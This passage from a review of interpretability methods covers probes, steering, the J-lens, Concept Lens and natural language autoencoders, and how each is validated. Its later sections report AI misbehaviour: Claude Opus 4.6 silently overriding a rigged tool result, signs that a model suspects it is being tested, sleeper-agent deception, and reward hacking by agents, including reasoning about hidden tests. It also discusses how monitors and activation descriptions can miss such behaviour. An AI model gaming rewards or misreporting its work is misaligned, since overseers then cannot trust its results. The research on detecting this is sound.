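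The RAVEL task, which Jing Huang and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests whether a method can separate several attributes of one entity. Suppose we copy the "continent" features from a prompt about Tokyo into one about Paris. The model should now place Paris in Asia but still give its language as French. Half the test questions ask about the edited attribute and half about another one. Swapping the whole activation would change both kinds of answer, and changing nothing would change neither, so both approaches score about 50%.

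The table shows results for Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. A mask learns which existing features to swap, while DAS learns new directions.

| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 53 (62) | 47 (53) | 47 (57) |
| Mask over sparse features | 64 (72) | 50 (57) | 55 (57) |
| Mask over single entries | 68 (80) | 53 (59) | 58 (64) |
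| DAS | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) |
| DAS with a simple nonlinear function | 84 (89) | 70 (79) | 72 (79) |
| DAS with a small neural network | 83 (89) | 70 (78) | 72 (79) |

DAS beat the mask over single entries by an average of 5 to 7 points here and by 4 to 9 on Gemma-2 2B. Masks over sparse features scored lower on average than masks over single entries for all three attributes in both models, so the sparse autoencoders gave no advantage on this task. The 58% for country is weak against a floor of about 50%, although that average includes layers that may not hold the attribute in a usable form.

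The last two rows come from a later competition, summarised in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025). One team added nonlinear functions to DAS and gained 8 to 12 points on average. Arad and colleagues repeat Sutter and colleagues' objection that a flexible enough method may learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model. The addition task offers a little evidence against this. A method flexible enough to invent any variable should have done better than plain DAS on the carry too, but the simpler nonlinear version averaged 53% there, compared with 54% for plain DAS.

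The carry results also show a limit of the benchmark. On Gemma, every method scored at chance, and on Llama the best score at any layer was 65%. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a nonlinear form. The benchmark specifies what should happen if a model follows the given algorithm, but not whether it does. A high score is therefore evidence for both the method and the algorithm, while a low score could mean that the method failed or that the model doesn't follow the algorithm.

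MIB's other track, which ranks methods for finding circuits, includes one model that avoids this ambiguity. Its developers trained it to use a known circuit for choosing between "Mary" and "John", so they know which connections between components matter. Each method was scored by how well it ranked these connections above the others (AUROC). Gradient-based estimates scored between 0.71 and 0.81, and a random ranking scored 0.44. Measuring each connection's effect directly, which should be more accurate than estimating it, scored only 0.28.

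Yet direct measurement was the best method on GPT-2 for the same task when methods were judged by how closely the circuit reproduced the model's behaviour. Mueller and colleagues suggest that its results may be uneven because they could only run it on fewer examples, and because it tests connections one at a time and so misses joint effects. One model with a known circuit isn't enough to settle which methods are best, but it shows that a method with a good behavioural score on one model won't necessarily find the right connections in another.

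### Keeping known concepts apart

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether steering with a sparse feature that tracks only one concept changes only that concept. They used a grammar to generate about 380,000 sentences with known labels for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and domain, such as news or science. They then trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

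As readouts, the features looked well separated, because most helped to predict only one concept. But each concept was split across many features, and a probe generally needed about ten of them to reach its full accuracy.

For steering, Mueller and colleagues took the feature that correlated best with each value of a concept, such as "science" or "past tense", and set it to five times its highest observed strength. Probes on the final layer measured the change in each value's log-odds. *Selectivity* is the change in the target value divided by the sum of the changes in all values of the other three concepts. Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model, the autoencoder and how strongly two of the concepts were correlated in its training data. Each target has seven to nine unrelated values, so at a selectivity of 0.5, the unrelated values moved, on average, about a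 quarter as much as the target.

The features did not interfere with one another: steering with two together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects (R² of at least 0.98). But features can be additive and still be poorly selective. Suppose feature A adds 2 to the log-odds of positive sentiment and 1 to those of science, and feature B adds 1 and 2. Together they add 3 to each, so the effects are perfectly additive even though each feature affects both concepts.

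An edit of five times the maximum is large enough to disturb the model generally, and the main selectivity scores use only this strength. Some of the side effects might disappear with smaller edits. The final-layer probes are only a stand-in for the text the model would write. Still, in this experiment, good readout scores on data with known labels clearly failed to predict what steering would do.

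### Small models trained on brackets

Researchers can train a small model on a formal task, for which they can calculate the exact value of every quantity a solution might need. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained transformers on sequences of nested brackets. Each model had two layers with one attention head each, and the basic task used 20 types of bracket. After "( [ {", the only closing bracket allowed is "}", because the most recent bracket still open, called the *top of the stack*, is "{". The *depth* is the number of open brackets, here three. The *distance* between two brackets is the number of steps between them in the tree that describes the nesting.

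Only the top of the stack is needed to choose the right closing bracket. The models chose it with 98% to 100% accuracy on pairs at least ten positions apart. Probes could at least partly read out the top of the stack, the depth and the distance. They identified the top of the stack with 100% accuracy, and their predictions of depth had a correlation of 0.67 with the true values. For distance the correlation was only 0.35, and the predictions were less accurate than always guessing the average. The distance result is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of all three signals as strongly decodable.

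Removing the depth directions from the residual stream didn't lower accuracy in harder versions of the task. Removing two distance directions had no effect either, while removing two random directions lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points. But when Sharma and colleagues blocked the second layer's attention to the top of the stack, accuracy fell by 97 points, compared with 1.4 points when they blocked a random connection.

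Part of the contrast comes from using two kinds of intervention. Sharma and colleagues also removed the top-of-stack direction from the residual stream, and this did much less damage than blocking attention. If they had compared all three quantities by the same method, the top of the stack would have looked much less important. The probes read the output of the final layer. If they removed the direction there too, the removal must have been incomplete, because the model has no other source of information for choosing the bracket type.

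Another test suggests that the models may use the probe directions after all. The second layer sets its attention by comparing two sets of vectors, called queries and keys. Removing 8 to 32 of the probe directions from these vectors lowered attention to the correct bracket by 0.78 to 0.89, from about 0.98. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the directions help to guide attention. But the activations have only 64 dimensions, so removing as many random directions might also lower attention, and the paper doesn't report that comparison. The safest conclusion is that the models don't need these directions in the residual stream once they have attended to the right bracket.

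### A number-base task

The second formal task has a textbook solution with several steps. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained ten-layer transformers to find one digit of a number N when it is written in base B. The position of the digit is D, counting from 0 on the right, and the answer is

y = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B.

For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, B^D is 16. Dividing 255 by 16 gives 15.94, which rounds down to 15, and the remainder after dividing 15 by 16 is 15. Three models with different random starting weights averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of N and B that they had not seen in training.

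Probes suggested that the models follow the textbook steps. At the token for D, the probes explained practically all the variation in the power and 96% of the variation in the quotient, while a linear regression on N, B and D explained only 25% and 50%, respectively. However, probes on untrained copies of the models did nearly as well in some cases, which means that much of what the probes could read came from the architecture and the data encoding.

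Darade and Thorat then tested what the output positions receive from the D token. They replaced only what attention carries along this route with values from a second prompt, the donor. In the example above, a donor with N = 100 has a quotient of 6.25, so the answer should change from 15 to 6 if the route carried the quotient.

| What differed in the donor | Original answer kept | Donor's answer given |
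|---|---|---|
| Only N | 100% | 0% |
| Only B | 100% | 0% |
| Only D | 0% | 99.84% |

The route therefore carries the digit position but not the power or the quotient, although both can be read at the token where the route starts. This is better evidence than a failed ablation because the donors that differed in D show that the swap can change the answer, so the lack of any effect from N and B isn't due to a weak intervention.

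Other tests fit this account. When Darade and Thorat blocked the route in layers 4 to 9, accuracy stayed at 99.75%, but blocking it in layers 1 to 9 reduced accuracy to 35%. They also found a smaller circuit that kept about 20% of the attention connections and did the task with 93.4% accuracy. In this circuit, N, B and D reached the output positions by mostly separate routes. They did not work out how the output positions combine the three numbers, and the models may still compute a quotient there. The result therefore rules out the textbook steps only along the route they tested.

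### Checks on the measures

Edited text can also provide a known answer. CEBaB, a 2022 benchmark, contains restaurant reviews that people edited to change only one aspect, such as the opinion of the food. (Klein's test of equally accurate probes used such pairs.) The difference between a model's outputs for the two versions estimates the true effect of that aspect. If a model predicts 4.1 stars for the original and 3.3 for the edit, the estimated effect is −0.8, and an explanation that predicts −0.2 is off by 0.6.

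This tests whether an explanation gets the size of an effect right, not which internal signal produces the effect, so it could not distinguish h1 from h2 in the three-signal model. Imperfect edits also make the estimate less accurate.

Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, checked faithfulness measures by spoiling explanations on purpose. They studied image classifiers and explanations that consist of concept directions, each with an importance for a given class. Their own measure, SURF (surrogate faithfulness), rebuilds the logit of each class as

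Σ_k importance_k × strength_k

and compares the result with the classifier's actual output.

The last layer is a weighted sum, so a perfect explanation of it is easy to construct. Kumar and Ahuja used the layer's own weights as the concepts and importances, then randomised the importances, and finally randomised the concepts as well. A sound measure should give zero error for the perfect explanation and a larger error after each randomisation. The table gives the average error in the class probabilities, from 0 to 1, when they rebuilt the output using SURF's method and those of two earlier measures.

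| Measure | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURF | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |
| ICE's measure | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| ConceptSHAP's measure | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |

ICE's measure doesn't use the importances, so random importances don't change its score. ConceptSHAP's measure uses a network with about a million parameters, trained to turn concept strengths back into activations. In the version shown, the completely random explanation scored much better than the perfect one. With random concepts, the network reproduced the classifier's top choice for 97.6% of images. Hewitt and Liang's control task revealed a similar problem in large probes.

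SURF passes this test partly by design, since its formula has the same form as the layer it explains. It also applies only to the last layer, and its error hardly rises between the two random explanations. It can still expose measures that are too lenient. Kumar and Ahuja applied SURF to seven published explanation methods on an object recognition task, and a sparse autoencoder had the lowest error, 0.195. Another method, HU-MCD, reproduced the classifier's top choice for 99.7% of images but had an error of 0.384 because it got the other probabilities wrong.

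### Where and how to measure an effect

To test a sparse feature in a language model, researchers often remove it and measure how far the next-token probabilities shift. The feature may be active at dozens of tokens, and they usually measure the shift at the token where it is most active. This apparently minor choice can change the result. In *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, Noël (2026) points out that this token depends on the autoencoder, so two autoencoders may be compared at different places in the text.

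To measure the consequences, Noël trained six autoencoders for each of two Gemma models. The six started from the same weights, so that their features would correspond, and differed in one training choice. Between any two of them, only 13.9% of corresponding features were most active at the same token in Gemma-2-2B, and 11.3% in Gemma-3-1B. For pairs of autoencoders that Google had released for Gemma, the figure was 30% to 48% of matching features.

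When Noël measured each autoencoder at its own preferred tokens, disagreement about particular features accounted for 7.6% of the variation in effects in Gemma-2-2B and 11.9% in Gemma-3-1B. At shared tokens, these figures fell to 0.0% and 2.4%. A different rule for choosing the shared tokens gave 0.0% and 6.3%, so token position explains almost all of the disagreement in Gemma-2-2B but perhaps only half of it in Gemma-3-1B.

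The choice of effect measure can reverse a conclusion. Noël compared rarely active features from a trained autoencoder with similarly rare ones from an untrained one. The trained features had 0.68 times the effect of the untrained ones, but 1.69 times the effect after Noël divided each effect by the size of the edit. Both differences were statistically significant. Neither result is wrong, because the unadjusted effect shows how much the model's output depends on the feature at its usual strength, and the adjusted effect shows how sensitive the output is to the feature's direction.

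Flip rates and effect sizes can also lead to different conclusions. Noël tested whether features that point directly towards output logits have larger effects, and found a correlation of 0.33 for the size-adjusted shift in probabilities but only 0.10 for the flip rate. The flip rate misses small shifts and doesn't measure how far an edit goes once the answer has changed. Only 1.7% to 11% of the edits caused a flip, and that rarity alone would weaken the correlation. Noël recommends reporting both measures. These findings concern ablation, and Noël does not extend them to swap-based scores such as RAVEL's.

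### From small models to large ones

None of the language models in these tests has more than 8 billion parameters, and the ones whose right answers are known with the most certainty are far smaller. Counterexamples found in small models carry over to larger ones more easily than rates do. The number-base models are enough to refute the rule that a model must use any intermediate result a probe can read, but they give no estimate of how often that rule fails in a large language model.

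Large effects from a single intervention may not carry over at all to other models or tasks. The bracket models have one attention head per layer, so when an experimenter blocks its connection to the right bracket, no other head in that layer can take over the way backup heads do in GPT-2 small. Sharma and colleagues also note that their tasks depend on finding a single token, which favours a mechanism that one blocked connection can disable. A task that combines several pieces of information might show a smaller contrast between signals that can only be read out and signals the model uses.

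Models can also solve the same task in different ways, so a circuit found in one model may not exist in another. One bracket model relied on attention in its first layer instead of its second, although it differed from the others only in its random starting weights. When Mueller and colleagues studied simple addition in larger models, their methods found faint signs of a carry in Llama-3.1 but not in Gemma-2. They think this is because Llama-3.1 treats a number such as 42 as one token, while Gemma-2 splits it into digits.

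A method's failures on cases with known answers are more informative than its successes. If a measure scores a random explanation above a perfect one, applying it to a larger model won't fix the fault. But a method that finds the right variable in a two-layer transformer may still miss it in a model that stores it nonlinearly or in several copies. MIB's tests on pretrained models come closer to these conditions, but we don't know whether those models use the variables that the benchmark specifies.

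## Reading activations out in words

The methods described so far test a concept that someone has already named, or rank sparse features that need labels. Three methods from 2026 instead read activations out as text. The J-lens ranks single words, Concept Lens ranks phrases, and natural language autoencoders write whole descriptions. All three can reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for. As with any other readout, their output needs to be tested for validity and for whether the model uses what it describes.

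### The J-lens

An older method, the logit lens, treats an activation from a middle layer as if it came from the last layer and converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. This works fairly well in late layers. Earlier layers represent information differently, so the logit lens often produces meaningless words there.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this difference with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. They measure how a small change to an activation at layer l and position t changes the last layer's residual stream at position t′, which is either the same position or a later one. They then average these rates of change over positions and 1,000 prompts:

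J_l = average of ∂h_(final, t′)/∂h_(l, t).

The result is one matrix per layer. To read an activation h, they multiply it by this matrix and apply the model's usual last steps, which rescale the result and compute a logit for each token:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_l·h)),

where W_U is the matrix that turns the last layer's residual stream into logits.

The J-lens therefore ranks words by the activation's estimated effect on the model's tendency to produce them, now or later in its output. It is close to activation times gradient, but it uses a gradient averaged over other texts instead of the gradient on the prompt being read. Suppose one unit of a signal raises the logit of "spider" by 2 in half of all contexts and by 0 in the other half. The average effect is 1, so a signal of strength 3 adds 3 to the score for "spider" on every prompt, even where later layers don't use it. A high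 rank means the activation would tend to make the model produce the word, but the model may not be using the signal on this prompt.

To test whether the model uses these directions, Gurnee and colleagues swapped one word's direction for another's. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. After they replaced the "spider" direction with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts of this kind, the swap made the answer that fit the new word the most likely one in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

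Such a swap could succeed just because the direction for "spider" contains some of the direction for "8". To check this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers' directions. Swapping the unspoken concepts took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17%, so the model seems to use the concept before it has computed the answer.

Other tests found words that the lens displayed but the model did not use for the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the tokens of the question that followed. The swap changed the model's answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but the model still wrote Spanish when they asked it to continue the passage. Across eight passages, the name of the language appeared in the lens about equally often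 for both kinds of task.

The model can also use information that the lens does not show, so a word's absence from the lens is weak evidence that the model lacks the information. Sonnet 4.5 broke lines of text at about the right width while no number words appeared in the lens. Swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the model was asked for the width, number words did appear in the lens, and the same swap changed its answer.

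Gurnee and colleagues also compared the J-lens with ordinary probe directions for unspoken concepts. They split each probe direction into a combination of up to 25 J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part typically explained only 10–15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. So most of the signal the probe read did not drive the answer. Gurnee and colleagues liken the J-lens part to the "global workspace" in a theory of how the human brain shares information between processes. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, written at the company's request, cautions that the space of J-lens directions may approximate the model's actual workspace but is not identical to it.

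### Concept Lens

The J-lens has one direction per token, so it cannot show a concept that takes several tokens. When Llama-3.1-8B has to infer "black hole" on the way to the answer "event horizon", the J-lens ranks "black" eighth but cannot distinguish a black hole from black coffee. Adding the directions for "black" and "hole" does not solve this, because "hole black" gives the same sum.

Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, introduced Concept Lens to rank whole phrases. It first takes high-ranking tokens from the J-lens and has the model complete each one into a phrase, using the original prompt as context. It then builds a representation of each phrase by inserting it into a fixed text, which asks the model to remember the concept and continues with "The capital of France is Paris." The phrase is the only part that varies, so differences between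 activations in the later sentence must come from the phrase. For a phrase C, the representation is

v_C = Σ_t α_t·(h_t(C) − μ_t),

where h_t(C) is the activation at position t of the later sentence, μ_t is the usual activation there, and the weights α_t add up to 1. Single words, whose J-lens directions are already known, serve to set the weights.

If v_C comes from a different layer than the activation h being read, the method finds a vector at h's layer with nearly the same J-lens effect. It then ranks phrases by the cosine between norm(J_l·v_C) and norm(J_l·h). Like the J-lens, it compares average effects on the output. It scores single words on the same scale, so both appear in one list.

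To test the representations against a known answer, Gong and colleagues split words that are normally single tokens into two pieces, such as "air" and "port", and built a representation from the pieces. Among the J-lens directions of 500 words, the one closest to this representation was the correct one in 98.0% to 99.8% of cases, depending on the model. Using the first piece or the average of both pieces identified the correct direction at most 66.8% of the time.

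The main test used 2,400 prompts that require an unstated concept that is several tokens long. The table gives averages over five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The R-lens is a later variant of the J-lens meant to work better in early layers. Template Lens uses a fixed list of 38,400 concepts.

| Method | Right concept among the candidates | Right concept in the top ten | Top ten if added to the candidates |
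|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Lens with J-lens | 43.5% | 36.6% | 89.0% |
| Concept Lens with R-lens | 61.7% | 54.5% | 89.9% |
| Template Lens | 25.7% | 21.7% | 74.0% |

Most failures occur because the method never proposes the right concept. The top-ten measure is lenient, since a concept counts if it reaches the top ten at any of several middle layers, but randomly ordered lists almost never succeed. The candidates also depend on the prompt's text, so a good candidate alone does not show that the activation contains the concept. Gong and colleagues therefore kept the candidates fixed and changed only the activation, and the ranking shifted towards the new activation's concept.

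To test whether the model uses these concepts, Gong and colleagues paired prompts that ask the same question about different concepts. They removed one concept's direction, added the other's, and checked whether the other prompt's answer appeared among the ten most likely tokens. These are the averages for the J-lens version:

| Edit | New answer in the top ten | Old answer still in the top ten |
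|---|---|---|
| Remove the old concept and add the new one | 46.0% | 16.2% |
| Add the new concept only | 40.3% | 32.1% |
| Remove the old concept only | 4.5% | 36.0% |
| Add a random direction of the same size | 3.4% | 93.9% |

The swaps show that many of these directions can redirect the model to a specific answer, which general damage would not do. The result of removal alone is harder to interpret because the random control only adds a direction. The representation of "black hole" might also contain some of "event horizon", in which case adding it would promote the answer directly. Success rates for the full swap range from 27.6% on Qwen3.6-27B to 60.2% on Llama-3.3-70B.

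### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in a few short paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built NLAs for three Claude models at Anthropic. An NLA has two parts, and both start as copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives an activation in place of one token of a fixed prompt and writes a description z. The *reconstructor* reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average of

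‖h − AR(z)‖²,

where AR(z) is the rebuilt activation. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the *fraction of variance explained*, which compares this error with the error from always guessing the average activation. If the average guess has an error of 1 and the rebuilt activations have an error of 0.3, the fraction is 0.7. The Claude NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

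This objective does not require the text to be true, or even readable. Readability comes from a first stage of training on summaries written by another Claude model, and from a penalty for drifting from that style. The summaries are guesses, because the prompt asked Claude to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each text.

Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader will learn the truth from the descriptions. Suppose a verbalizer swapped the words "reward" and "penalty" in its descriptions, and the reconstructor swapped them back before reading. Every rebuilt activation would be the same, but a person would read the opposite of what the original description meant.

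The first stage of training makes such a complete exchange unlikely in practice, but a less extreme case has occurred. Zhang and Turner, in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, trained one NLA to start from implausible descriptions. According to Denamganaï's summary, it explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a standard NLA, but a language model judged only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard one. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, conclude more generally that good reconstruction shows that a description is enough to identify an activation, but not that it correctly explains what the activation does.

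### Checking the descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions in five settings where they could predict what an activation should contain, and results improved during training in all five. Some gains were small, such as from 83% to 86% on a classification task for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers also checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so it depends little on exact wording.

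Many individual claims were still false. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentioned. Claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more often true. Deleting a true claim usually harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims. These checks cover only claims about the input text, which anyone can verify by reading it. Auditors most want to rely on claims about what the model believes or plans, which are harder to check.

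Longer training does not reliably make the descriptions more accurate. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat for the Claude models, but *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that unsupported details increased during standard training of NLAs for Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models. Chen limited the increase by having the reconstructor predict the whole range of activations that fit a description instead of just one.

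In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, a book's historical period and an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. But the descriptions became less informative about historical periods and mathematical techniques later in training, even as reconstruction kept improving. Rewarding true claims and penalising false ones briefly at the end of training made the descriptions more accurate, but doing so throughout made them vague.

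### Independent tests on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treated the descriptions as hypotheses and tested them with other methods.

In one case, Opus 4.6 had to use a tool for a sum whose answer is 491. The tool was rigged to return 492, but the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that. An attribution graph supported this: features for "ends with 91" were already active on the original question, and the model's own answer influenced its response more than the tool's did. The descriptions also referred to deception at the token where the model gave its answer, which the graph does not test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret these references as the model registering the discrepancy, not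 planning to deceive.

In another case, early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions referred to the user's supposed native language well before the model switched. This led the auditors to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. These examples are good evidence for the suspected cause because they do not depend on reading activations.

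Outside the audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested descriptions by editing them. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme with "rabbit", they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and made matching changes elsewhere in it. They then rebuilt activations from the original and edited descriptions and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model ended the line with "mouse" or a related rhyme about half the time. This shows that the edited part of the description corresponds to a direction that can affect the output, but not that the rest of the description is accurate, and the rest included invented lines of verse.

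The largest set of tests concerned evaluation awareness. The researchers took descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response and flagged it if any description indicated that the model thought it was being tested. They flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were about designing evaluations. They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 evaluations the model never mentioned being tested.

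They then made changes that should make the model more or less likely to suspect a test. Steering towards evaluation awareness raised the flagged share on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it. Rewriting prompts to be more realistic lowered the share or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations, although several of the differences were within noise.

These results show that the descriptions vary with something that differs between tests and ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld object that a signal for artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would differ in the same way. Devbunova's probes for evaluation awareness had this problem. In the steering test, the researchers also edited every layer, including the one that the verbalizer reads, so a verbalizer that correctly described the added direction would pass even if the model made no use of it.

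### Provenance and truth

Denamganaï separates two properties of a description, its *provenance* and its *truth*. A description has the right provenance if it was produced from the conversation that gave rise to the activation. This is different from origin tracing, which concerns the signal inside the network. A description is true if what it states holds for the activation. Denamganaï counts it as true if the conversation up to that point makes it true, which is a simplification because an activation may not contain every detail of the conversation.

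Suppose a user asks how to comply with trademark law when naming an app, and the description produced from this conversation is "The user asks about *copyright* compliance." The description comes from the right conversation, but it is false. Another user asks about trademark rules for a clothing shop, and the description of that conversation is "The user asks about trademark compliance." This second description is also true of the first conversation, although it was written for the second.

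A common test gives a judge evidence about an activation and several descriptions, one from the right conversation and the rest from others. If the others concern a recipe, a poem and a software bug, the judge can pick the false description about copyright because it is the only one about law. If the descriptions included the one from the clothing shop, choosing it would count as an error even though it is true. Success therefore shows only that the judge matched a description to its conversation. To test truth, all the descriptions must come from the same conversation, and some must be correct and others incorrect.

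Denamganaï built both kinds of line-up for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. A language model wrote a short, true description of each conversation and then made false rivals by changing one or two claims. Each line-up had up to eight rivals. The score is the share of rivals that the true description beats, so guessing gives 0.5. Because a true description can stand out even without evidence, Denamganaï also repeated each test with evidence from the wrong conversation. The *gain* is

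(score − score with wrong evidence)/(1 − score with wrong evidence).

A judge reading the text from Qwen's NLA scored 0.615 with the right evidence and 0.563 with the wrong evidence, a gain of 0.052 out of a possible 0.437, or 12%. The table gives Qwen's results over 96 conversations. For the last column, Denamganaï reworded the true description so that it no longer shared phrasing with the rival descriptions.

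| Evidence and reader | Score against other conversations | Score against false rivals | Gain against false rivals | Gain after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript, language model | 0.970 | 0.999 | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| NLA description, language model | 0.857 | 0.615 | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| NLA description, its reconstructor | 0.786 | 0.526 | 17.8% | 2.0% |
| Activation, linear probe | 0.857 | 0.658 | 17.3% | 4.9% |

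The NLA's text usually identified the right conversation but rarely helped tell true claims from false ones. Gemma's NLA did somewhat better, with a gain of about 25%. The transcript's near-perfect result is partly due to the test's design, because Denamganaï kept only rivals that another judge had rejected after reading the transcript.

The NLA's text can be true even when the gain is low. The text may omit the detail that the rivals change, or the activation may not contain that detail. The activation comes from a single token near the end of the conversation, and the probe's small gain suggests that little of the detail was easy to read there. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) takes a more direct approach and judges each claim separately on whether it is true of the activation and grounded in it. It does not judge whether the claims describe what the model computes next.

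In a second experiment, Denamganaï tested whether NLA descriptions reveal that a hint caused the model's answer, which the transcript does not settle. The models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is D. If a model chose D only when the hint was present, the hint had caused the answer. Linear probes trained to detect this from the activation just before the answer reached AUROCs of 0.72 and 0.73 on Qwen's two sets of questions and 0.76 and 0.87 on Gemma's. But none of the 465 NLA descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint, and readers of the descriptions gained at most 8%. Bazzani and Mossing likewise found that their NLAs stopped improving at a similar task early in training. Denamganaï read the descriptions at only one position, so descriptions at the hint itself might have mentioned it.

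## Whether a detector needs a signal the model uses

A probe can pick out answers that a hint caused, as Denamganaï's did, whether or not the model uses the direction that the probe reads. Researchers disagree about whether this is good enough for a safety monitor. Goodfire, an interpretability company, takes the view that it is in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), for which its researchers found a signal that accompanies cheating and built detectors on it. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) warns that a monitor built on one feature can miss the same behaviour when the model produces it in another way. The survey by Barez and colleagues raises three objections to probes, which it calls the "probe causality problem": they may detect something that only correlates with the target, a flexible probe may exploit noise, and later layers may never use what the probe reads. The first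 two problems can make a detector give wrong answers, but the third need not.

### What each side has to assume

In the three-signal model, whose output is 2·h1 + h3, a detector that reads h2 always correctly predicts whether the answer is "yes", although the model doesn't use h2. It works because h2 and the answer both follow x. If h2 followed x only in English texts and stayed at 0 in other languages, the detector would fail in those languages, while the model would answer as before. A detector that reads h1 would still work.

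However, a detector can fail even if it reads a signal the model uses. Suppose a new kind of input activates a fourth signal, h4, and the output becomes 2·h1 + h3 + 5·h4. If h1 and h3 are +1 and h4 is −1, the output is −2. The h1 detector outputs "yes" while the model's answer is "no", even though h1 still contributes to the output.

So the case for readout requires that whatever links the signal to the behaviour in the test data also links them in deployment, while the case for use requires that the behaviour keep depending on the same signal. *From Correlation to Cause* gives an example where the second requirement isn't met. It studies a sparse feature linked to a model's prediction of the name "Mary", and finds that the model can also predict "Mary" through other features. The feature still indicated the prediction when the prompt was reworded, but it was much less dependable for suppressing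 the prediction.

For some behaviours, there is reason to expect a stable link between the signal and the behaviour. In a post on detecting "sleeper agents", models with a hidden harmful behaviour, Anthropic suggests that it may be very hard for a model to act deceptively without "thinking" about deception. If a model needs the concept of deception to deceive, a valid readout of that concept should keep working in new settings. But this assumes that the model uses the concept, which needs evidence for each behaviour.

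Hallucination is a different case. Goodfire cites earlier findings that models have internal signals about their own hallucinations but don't seem to use them properly. A model that acted on such a signal might not make the false statement, so requiring detectors to read signals the model uses could exclude the most helpful signals.

Choosing signals for their effect on the output doesn't guarantee better detection. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, picked neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered behaviour about as well as trained methods. The comparison with classifiers doesn't isolate the effect of choosing signals the model uses, because the classifiers also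 had labels to learn from.

### Goodfire's reward-hacking probes

Reward hacking means earning a training reward or test score without doing the intended task, for example by exploiting a bug in the grader. Goodfire studied three openly available models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three benchmarks for AI agents and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs. Its examples include reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution against instructions, so the count covers behavior that varies widely in seriousness.

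Goodfire found the signal by taking the difference between average activations on simple, artificial code examples. It then looked for the internet texts that activate this direction most strongly. One describes computers designed to be fast only when someone runs a speed test. Another describes an image-conversion system that cheated by hiding information in its output. Neither text shows an agent writing code, which is good evidence that the direction responds to more than the format of the original examples.

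These texts are about cheating, but a monitor has to recognise when a model is actually cheating. A direction for the topic could also activate when an honest agent discusses how to prevent reward hacking. Goodfire reports that its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch hacks that a language model misses when reading the agent's written reasoning. The second result matters more here because it suggests that the probes don't depend entirely on the agent openly admitting the hack in its text.

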